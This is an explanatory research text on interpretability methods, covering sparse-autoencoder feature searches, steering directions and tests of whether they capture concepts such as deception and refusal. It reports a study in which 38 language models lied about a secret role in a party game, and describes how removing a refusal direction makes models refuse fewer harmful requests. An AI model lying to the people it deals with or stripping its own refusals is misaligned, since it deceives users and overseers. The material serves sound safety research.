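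The strongest features often respond to punctuation, grammar or particular words. To filter these out, the researchers kept features that fired on every prompt in a set and dropped those that also fired on contrasting prompts. For example, they asked Claude about itself in several ways and used a question about the weather as the contrast. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, robots and insincerely answering "I'm fine".

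A few prompts aren't enough to rule out coincidental matches in a large catalogue. If 10,000 features each fired on a random fifth of all prompts, about one would fire on all five prompts about lying and on none of five honest ones. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point about tests that involve searching tens of thousands of features for the single best one.

A prompt search can find features that nobody would have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had, although it can't do this. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When the researchers set the feature to twice its highest recorded strength, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget. A label search for "deception" would probably not have returned this feature.

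The strongest features in a prompt aren't always the ones that most affect the answer. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was only the 70th strongest in the prompt, and the one for California was 97th. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. When the researchers instead ranked features by attribution, which multiplies a feature's strength by an estimate of how much each unit of it changes the answer, eight of the top ten were among the ten most influential. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a search by strength alone can rank a relevant feature far down the list.

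Templeton and colleagues also used the same prompts to build directions by subtraction in a few cases. They couldn't tell what these directions represented from the texts that scored highest on them, and most failed to steer the model even where a feature succeeded. This fits the earlier finding that directions built from only 8 stories per side agree poorly with each other. A handful of prompts may be enough to pick a feature from a catalogue but not to estimate the thousands of coordinates in a direction. The comparison could come out differently with hundreds of texts.

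Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used whole datasets instead of a few prompts. They scored each feature by how much more often it fires on safety-related prompts than on ordinary instructions:

score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the share of safety-related prompts on which the feature fires, and q is the share of ordinary prompts on which it fires. A rare feature with p = 2% and q = 0.1% scores 3.0, while a feature with p = 60% and q = 40% scores 0.8. Ranking by p − q would reverse their order. A feature for biological weapons had one of the highest scores.

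Li and colleagues also compared this firing-based method with choosing features by their labels. A language model read the labels of 129,130 features and marked 11,470 as safety-related. The researchers then used each method's list of features to choose training data meant to teach models to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones. The share of unsafe answers was about the same with both lists. But with the label-based list, a Llama model refused 39% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 28% for the firing-based list. For a Qwen model, the shares were 19% and 16%.

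This is an indirect test of the search, since much happens between choosing features and training a model. The list based on firing also includes features that aren't about safety, such as those for health statistics and academic roles, because safety datasets often mention these topics.

### Browsing the neighbours of a known feature

The third way to search the catalogue is to start from a useful feature and list the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with it. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further away the Isle of Skye and a French wine region. An immunology feature had neighbours for vaccines and particular diseases, but also a separate group for legal and social immunity, which have little in common with immunology beyond the word "immunity".

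The researchers conclude that close neighbours consistently have related meanings. They support this with examples and maps, but they do not count how many neighbours are unrelated, compare the results with chance, or check for hubs.

Even accurate neighbours may not lead to the right safety concept. Scaling Monosemanticity also describes the neighbourhood of the internal-conflict feature from the forgetting test. It contains related features for trade-offs, opposing principles, legal conflict, reluctance and guilt. Someone who started there and looked only at neighbours might never reach a feature for lying.

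### Features that split or never appear

A larger catalogue divides a concept more finely. Among the catalogues built from Claude's activations, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. These features had similar directions, but those in the larger catalogues had more specific meanings. If deception splits in the same way, a search may return a feature for lies in politics and miss the one for lies in games. Turning off only the feature it returned would then leave most lies unaffected.

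Some concepts have no feature. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest catalogue. They ran a prompt about each borough and had a person judge the labels of the five strongest features, so labelling errors could account for some of the missing 40%.

Whether a concept has its own feature depends mostly on how often it occurs. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one in N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. With 12 million features in use, that is about one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" fire together for New York City, but a search for a single label won't find it.

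No one has a list of the correct features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation combined about 20 directions, and each SAE had 3,200 entries, enough for every direction. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a catalogue can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the directions that make them up.

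The test is harder than reality in one respect, because its artificial directions interfere with each other more. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, and only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But the artificial directions occur independently, while real concepts often occur together, which could make real concepts harder to separate.

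### What a partly random catalogue can do

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each SAE random. In one version, every feature's direction was a fixed random vector, and only the encoder could learn when each feature should fire. They then picked the single best feature for each concept, such as sentiment or the language of a text. These features classified texts with an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as the best features from an ordinary SAE.

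A feature can therefore detect a concept well even though its direction is meaningless. In a catalogue of such features, running a prompt would still lead to useful features, but browsing neighbours would not, because related features would be no closer in direction than unrelated ones. The orderly neighbourhoods in Claude's catalogues are evidence that the feature directions were not random, which good labels alone would not have shown.

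Random directions were less useful for changing what the model wrote. The researchers tested whether swapping feature strengths could change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. An ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the version with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

The paper's main claim is that random baselines match trained SAEs. The evidence comes mostly from another version of the baseline, in which directions could move during training as long as their cosine with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. This version scored 0.88 on the label test, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and edited facts about as well. But a unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, and training can point that component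 in any perpendicular direction. This baseline is far from random, so its success is weaker evidence against SAEs than the result with fixed directions.

### Deception features that did not stop the lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features found in a search for deception actually control lying. They used a party game in which a hidden minority wins if the others elect its leader. The prompt gives the model the leader's role and a made-up record of five rounds, and ends with other players asking directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once in 2 to 30 trials each.

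For the steering test, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They searched a catalogue from the company Goodfire for labels related to deception, lying, identity and secret plans, and picked more than 100 features by hand. They could set each feature from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (its maximum).

Turning a deception feature all the way down never stopped the model from lying. The model lied with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at both its lowest and highest settings. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the feature controls worked for at least some concepts.

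There were three exceptions. Fully suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up the feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

The paper gives no lie rates for the individual settings. Without steering, the model lied in at least 90% of trials. If a feature lowered this rate to 60%, the model would still probably lie in a single run. The results are therefore good evidence that none of these features reliably stops the model from lying, but some could still have made lying less likely.

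### Four explanations for the failure

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The feature fires on something other than the model's own lies | In Gemma 2, most deception features stayed silent during lies |
| Missing feature | Raw activations separate lies from honest answers, but the features don't | Not tested |
| Split feature | Several features each fire on some lies, and only suppressing them together works | Suppressing three sometimes worked, but damaged the text |
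| Ineffective steering | The feature fires on lies, but changing it doesn't change the answer | Not tested for the deception features in Llama |

The problem with the strongest evidence is that labels can mislead. DeLeeuw and colleagues checked which features fired while Gemma 2 lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most cases, and only a feature labelled for secrecy fired reliably. The labels may still be accurate for the texts they were based on, since a feature can respond to stories about betrayal without responding when the model itself misleads someone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

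The study checked whether deception features fired in Gemma but did its steering in Llama, so we don't know whether the features it suppressed were active. If they were silent, as Gemma's were, we should expect the steering result, because suppressing a feature whose strength is already zero changes nothing.

It is also plausible that the SAE has no feature for the concept. The SAE that the researchers downloaded for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has about 65,000 features. If the frequency rule from Claude holds for this SAE, a concept needs to occur about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature. Lying in general may be that common, but lying about one's own secret role in a game probably isn't.

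A separate experiment in the study gives weak evidence that the catalogue contains the right features. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared feature strengths between the cases where it traded and those where it refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the features that differed most had labels like "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". Features from an 8-billion-parameter model also separated the responses, though a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them. The features may therefore reflect differences in wording rather than a decision inside the model. The experiment also tested for trading on inside information, which is different from lying about it.

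Splitting and ineffective steering are harder to judge. Suppressing three features at once may have removed several parts of a split concept, or it may have damaged the model so much that it could no longer play the game. The SAE also covers only one layer, and other layers still have access to the model's role and its instruction to win. Both successful interventions in Claude's forgetting test amplified a feature, one for internal conflict and one for honesty, so amplifying honesty may work even where suppressing deception doesn't.

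### How much of this is geometry?

Distorted activation geometry can't explain a bad result from a label search, because the search compares only words. The text-embedding model has its own geometry, and vague labels could be hubs in it, ranking high for many unrelated queries. But *The Secret Agenda* reports trying more than 100 features, so a distorted ranking would have had to exclude the right feature from all of those. That is unlikely if the feature's label mentioned deception, and if it didn't, the search missed the feature because of its label.

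A shared offset is also unlikely to distort a prompt search much. If every activation contains the same vector μ, it adds the constant eᵢ·μ to a feature's score, and training can cancel this with the bias bᵢ. High-variance coordinates and unusual tokens can still affect the results, and several of Claude's features fired strongly on the token that opens every text. Only a neighbour search relies on cosine similarity between directions, and *The Secret Agenda* didn't use one.

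Geometry probably explains little of the failure to find and control deception through labelled features. Where a feature exists, a bad label is the more likely cause. Texts written from the default labels failed to activate the feature 62 to 84% of the time, and stronger labelling models cut that failure rate considerably in two of the three models. Better labels can't help when a concept has no feature, and nobody has measured how many of the distinctions relevant to deception lack one. The easiest way to tell a bad label from a missing feature is to run the model on known lies and matched honest answers, see which features activate differently, and only then read their labels.

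## Testing whether the result is the concept

A search for deception can return 200 convincing texts even if the direction behind it represents nervousness, a formal style or a topic such as medicine. Several tests can reveal this, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort, because a search that fails them doesn't need the more demanding ones.

| Test | What it requires | Error it can catch |
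|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search without the largest coordinates | The stored activations | A few rogue dimensions decide the ranking |
| Compare with random and shuffled-label directions | Some labelled texts | Almost any direction would score as well |
| Use new topics and formats | New labelled texts | The direction follows the topic, wording or template of its training texts |
| Plant a known confounder | A deliberately skewed dataset and a new direction built from it | The method lets unrelated differences into the direction |
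| Intervene on the model | New model outputs and someone to judge them | The direction has no influence on behaviour |

None of these tests is designed to catch wrong labels. If the texts labelled as lies are mostly honest mistakes, a direction that represents factual error could pass every test.

### Deleted coordinates and control directions

We repeat the search without the one to three coordinates that contribute most to the scores and count how many of the original top 200 texts remain in the top 200. Two unrelated lists of 200 from a collection of 100,000 would share 0.4 texts on average. If 180 remain, the deleted coordinates hardly matter, but if 20 remain, they largely determine the ranking. Labelled examples can then show which list is better.

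Random directions should have the same covariance as the activations, just as they should when comparing directions. Shuffled labels test the whole procedure, so every shuffle has to repeat all the choices the researcher made. If the deception direction comes from the best of 32 layers, each shuffled direction should also come from its own best layer. Otherwise the real direction has 32 chances to score well, while each control has only one.

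A control can also be too weak. Basavaraj and Kumar trained small language models while removing the part of each attention head's output that lies along the vector the head reads from the current token. This lowered the prediction loss by a small but consistent 0.0029 over eight paired runs, while removing the part along a fixed random direction had no clear effect. But they note that the two edits may differ in size. An output usually extends less far along a random direction, so removing that part changes the output less. A stricter control would remove the same amount in both cases.

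### New topics and formats

A direction can outperform these controls by detecting something real that correlates with the concept but isn't the concept. Testing the direction on new texts where only one of the two is present can reveal this.

Scherbakov and colleagues left one language or one genre out of the training stories, built each direction from the rest and tested it on the omitted stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.997 in all three models. They also presented the same stories in five formats, such as plain text, a user's message or an assistant's reply. In Qwen3-8B, directions from different formats had average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.97.

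These results rule out dependence on one language or format, but all the stories for a concept came from the same short description. If that description led the writers to make liars nervous, the liars would be nervous in every language and genre. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had a harder test. They did well when only the system prompt changed but much worse on role-playing scenarios.

Changing one thing at a time helps show why a direction fails. If a direction works on new topics in the old format but fails on old topics in a new format, the format is the likely problem. If the topic and format both change at once, a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

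### Planting a topic on purpose

A more direct way to test for confounders is to build one into the data and measure how much of it ends up in the direction. Suppose that a share p₊ of the deceptive texts and a share p₋ of the honest ones are about medicine. If topic and deception have separate effects on the activations, then

difference of means = d + (p₊ − p₋)t

where d is the true deception direction and t is the difference between medical and other texts. With d of length 3, t of length 6 and a right angle between them, we get:

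| Medical share of deceptive and honest texts | Cosine with deception | Cosine with medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 50% and 20% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 90% and 20% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

More texts with the same imbalance wouldn't help, because the topic is a constant part of the difference and doesn't average out like noise.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran such a test on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They used activations to sort the instructions in the data into five topics. They made two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% from a single topic. They steered a model with the resulting directions and scored its answers from 0 to 2, combining ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

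| How they built the direction | Training set | Score | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept mean minus the mean over all concepts | Natural mix | 0.565 | Not reported |
| The same | Skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| The same, with the known topic direction removed | Skewed | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The planted topic cut the score by 46%. The direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, which means the topic made up 72% of its squared length. Removing the topic direction restored the score, so the loss can't have come only from less varied examples.

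The last row is the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, which needs concept labels but no topic labels. It gives each direction u in activation space a value:

value of u = spread of the concept's texts along u − r × average spread of other concepts' texts along u

Spread here means the average squared distance from the common centre, and r sets how strongly the method penalises directions that other concepts share. The method keeps the directions with the highest values and removes the rest from the difference of means. Its score was only 12% lower on the skewed data than on the natural mix.

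This works when texts about other concepts also vary in the confounder, as they do in topic. If only the deception stories contain nervous people, the method will tend to keep nervousness as part of deception. The test also measured steering, not retrieval. To test a search, we could plant a topic in the same way and count the honest texts about it among the top results.

### When the training pairs disagree

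A direction is an average over text pairs, so it can hide disagreement between them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined this with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as a preference for small immediate rewards or a willingness to manipulate people. Braun recorded Llama 2 7B Chat's activations on 250 questions per dataset, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't, and averaged the differences to get a direction. Braun then added this direction to the activations on 500 new questions.

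Steering made the matching answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A direction with no real effect should give about 50%, so for some behaviours steering was no more reliable than a direction with no effect.

Steering worked better in datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and their mean. If all differences have the same length, then

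agreement = length of the mean difference / length of a single difference

because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Braun reports the inverse of this ratio, which was about 2 in the most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable ones. That implies an agreement of about 0.5 in the former and below 0.25 in the latter.

Agreement between the individual differences and their mean takes little compute to measure, even before any intervention. Pure noise also produces some agreement, because each difference is part of the mean. With n unrelated differences, agreement is about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.32 for 10. An agreement of 0.3 is therefore informative with 250 pairs but not with 10.

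Agreement between the differences can also be high for the wrong reason. When Braun added to each prompt an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed much more, but the resulting directions were not clearly better at steering. Agreement probably rose because every difference then contained the same instruction, so it should be compared only between datasets with the same prompt design.

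Steering also worked better in datasets where the two groups of activations were further apart along the direction. In the less steerable datasets, the groups overlapped along the difference of means, but a trained classifier, linear discriminant analysis, still separated them completely. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly, because the classifier was trained on 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of its training data when there are more coordinates than activations.

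All of these results come from one model and multiple-choice questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, lists both as limitations.

### Refusal as a case confirmed by intervention

Refusal is the best-known safety concept whose direction researchers have confirmed by changing model behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse fewer, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

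Testing both adding and removing a direction is more convincing than testing only one. A large added vector might produce refusals by confusing the model, but that wouldn't explain why removing the same direction reduces them.

Later work makes it less clear what the direction represents. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. When a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) stopped a model from refusing a request, the model could still represent the request as harmful. A search with the refusal direction could miss such requests.

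*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 sets of refusals, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacked an ability. Steering with any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals, so the steering results confirmed that the directions affect refusal but couldn't be used to distinguish them.

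*COSMIC* uses cosine similarity to choose both the direction and the layer. Its researchers compute candidate directions across the model's layers. Adding a good candidate should make activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and removing it should do the reverse. The researchers pick the candidate with the highest total cosine similarity, without looking at any output, and then test how it affects what the model writes on separate prompts. The chosen directions generally worked about as well as those an earlier method chose by looking for typical refusal words.

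The second step mattered for Gemma-2-27B. Its activations on harmful and harmless prompts had an unusually high cosine similarity, which the researchers suggest could make a good refusal direction extremely hard to extract. Adding the chosen direction one way made the model refuse only about 3% of harmless requests, but a second method, which accounts for a baseline level along the direction, made it refuse 76%. The high cosine similarity may have come mostly from a shared offset. The model did have a usable direction, so an intervention can fail because of its method even when the direction is good.

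The researchers also tested whether the method still worked when a system prompt made the models refuse everything. Adding the system prompt only to the prompts for choosing between candidates hardly changed the results. Adding it to the prompts for building the candidates as well reduced the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5-72B refused under steering from 63% to 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell only from 100% to 95%. Choosing a direction by cosine can't make up for a lack of contrast in the texts used to build the candidates.

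The strength of the intervention also matters. In models with weakened refusals, adding the direction at normal strength reduced harmful answers, but doubling or tripling the strength had inconsistent effects. At higher strength, one Gemma model gave more harmful answers than it did without steering, so testing only one strength could have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Steering with the story directions

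Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering on a much wider range of concepts. For each of 1,035 of their concept pairs, a language model wrote 24 prompts that touched on the theme without favouring either side, such as a request for a post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. They then added each direction or its opposite to a model's activations while it answered. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

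| Model | Average score at the best layer and strength | Repetitive answers when steering towards the first concept | Repetitive answers when steering towards its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.24 | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.27 | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.18 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

An answer rated 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency would score 1.2, so the concept is typically noticeable in the answer, but the result is not clean. The repetition rates are for the highest strength tested, where the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

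To measure how much steering contributed, the researchers also compared each steered answer with an unsteered one to the same prompt, because an unsteered answer can already favour one side. The improvement grew with steering strength in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, steering towards the opposite concept helped most at the middle strength and less at the highest, where repetition was also worst.

In another experiment, they compared steering models towards safety with steering them in random directions of the same length. The prompts contained an optimised string of tokens that leads models to give harmful answers. Steering towards safety lowered the average harmfulness score, on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama. Random directions lowered it to 0.377 in Qwen and 0.332 in Llama. About a third of the drop in Qwen could therefore have come from disturbing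 the activations in any direction, rather than from anything specific to safety, compared with about 6% in Llama.

### Why detecting and steering can come apart

A direction v of length 1 detects a concept well if texts with and without the concept are far apart along v. It steers well if moving an activation along v changes what later layers do with it. For a small push of size α, these are roughly:

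detection: v·(μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

steering: α(v·g)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations with and without the concept, σ is the spread within each group along v, and g is the direction in which the probability of the behaviour increases fastest. The difference μ₊ − μ₋ need not point in the same direction as g.

Suppose one coordinate indicates that a conversation involves lying, but later layers don't use it when choosing an answer. It can be used to detect lying, but changing it won't affect whether the model lies. Another coordinate might stay near zero on all ordinary texts, yet make the model lie if someone raises it far enough, so it would work for steering but be useless for a search.

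In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. But adding the difference between the mean activations for invented and real cases made the model refuse less and invent more. A direction built from the output vectors of typical refusal words was better at making the model refuse, but it detected invented names only weakly.

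For another behaviour, a single direction separated answers with unwanted formatting marks around computer-readable text from answers without them. Adding the same direction removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions did so.

The study also reports a cosine of 0.12 between the refusal direction and a detection direction built from output words. The value was almost identical before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, so the researchers conclude that this geometry arises in pretraining. A simpler explanation is that both directions come from short word lists that share "I", "The" and "It". If all the words' vectors were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11, so the reported value probably reflects the lists more than the model. The main result doesn't depend on it, because a detection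 direction built from activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

When steering fails, as it did with the labelled deception features in Llama, the direction may still be a good detector. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper on causal evidence, argues that successful steering gives researchers a way to control the behaviour. They would need more evidence to show that the model itself uses the direction to represent the concept. For a text search, testing detection on held-out examples is more relevant than testing steering.

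### A worked audit with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to find deceptive replies among 100,000 customer-service chats. The researcher builds a deception direction from 500 matched story pairs, averages the activations over each reply, ranks the chats by cosine and keeps the top 200. Human readers have labelled 400 other chats, half of them deceptive.

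| Check | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Random-pair cosine | 0.84 between unrelated chats | Centre the chats, but not the direction |
| Hub check with 1,000 unrelated queries | 46 of the top 200 chats appear in at least 50 other lists, when chance would give about 2 lists per chat | Don't use this list; check again after the correction |
| Correction | After centring and standardising, only 4 of the top 200 are hubs, and 183 stay in the list without the three largest coordinates | Keep the correction, flag the 4 hubs and don't re-rank |
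| Control score | AUROC of 0.86 on the labelled chats; 95th percentile of 0.71 for random directions and 0.57 for shuffled labels | Continue, because the direction carries information about the labels |
| Confounder check | 0.59 on 120 labelled chats in which honest and deceptive replies are equally apologetic | Rebuild the direction |
| Held-out result for the rebuilt direction | 0.83 on chats about new products; 0.61 on reports by AI agents | Use it on chats, but not on agent reports |

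The confounder check changes the outcome most. The liars in the stories apologised a lot, and many of the deceptive replies in the labelled chats also contained apologies, so the direction could reach 0.86 largely by detecting apologies. With 60 chats on each side, the score of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.05 and is barely distinguishable from guessing. The researcher writes new stories in which honest people apologise just as often, rebuilds the direction and repeats the earlier checks before looking at the held-out chats.

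On those held-out chats, the rebuilt direction finds 16% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that 1% of the honest ones exceed. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chats are deceptive, the search returns about 160 of them along with 990 honest chats. The researcher decides it is worth reading about 1,150 chats to find 160 deceptive ones, but doesn't use the search to estimate how common deception is or to conclude that the chats below the threshold are honest.

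The researcher doesn't steer the model, because the result wouldn't change any of these decisions.
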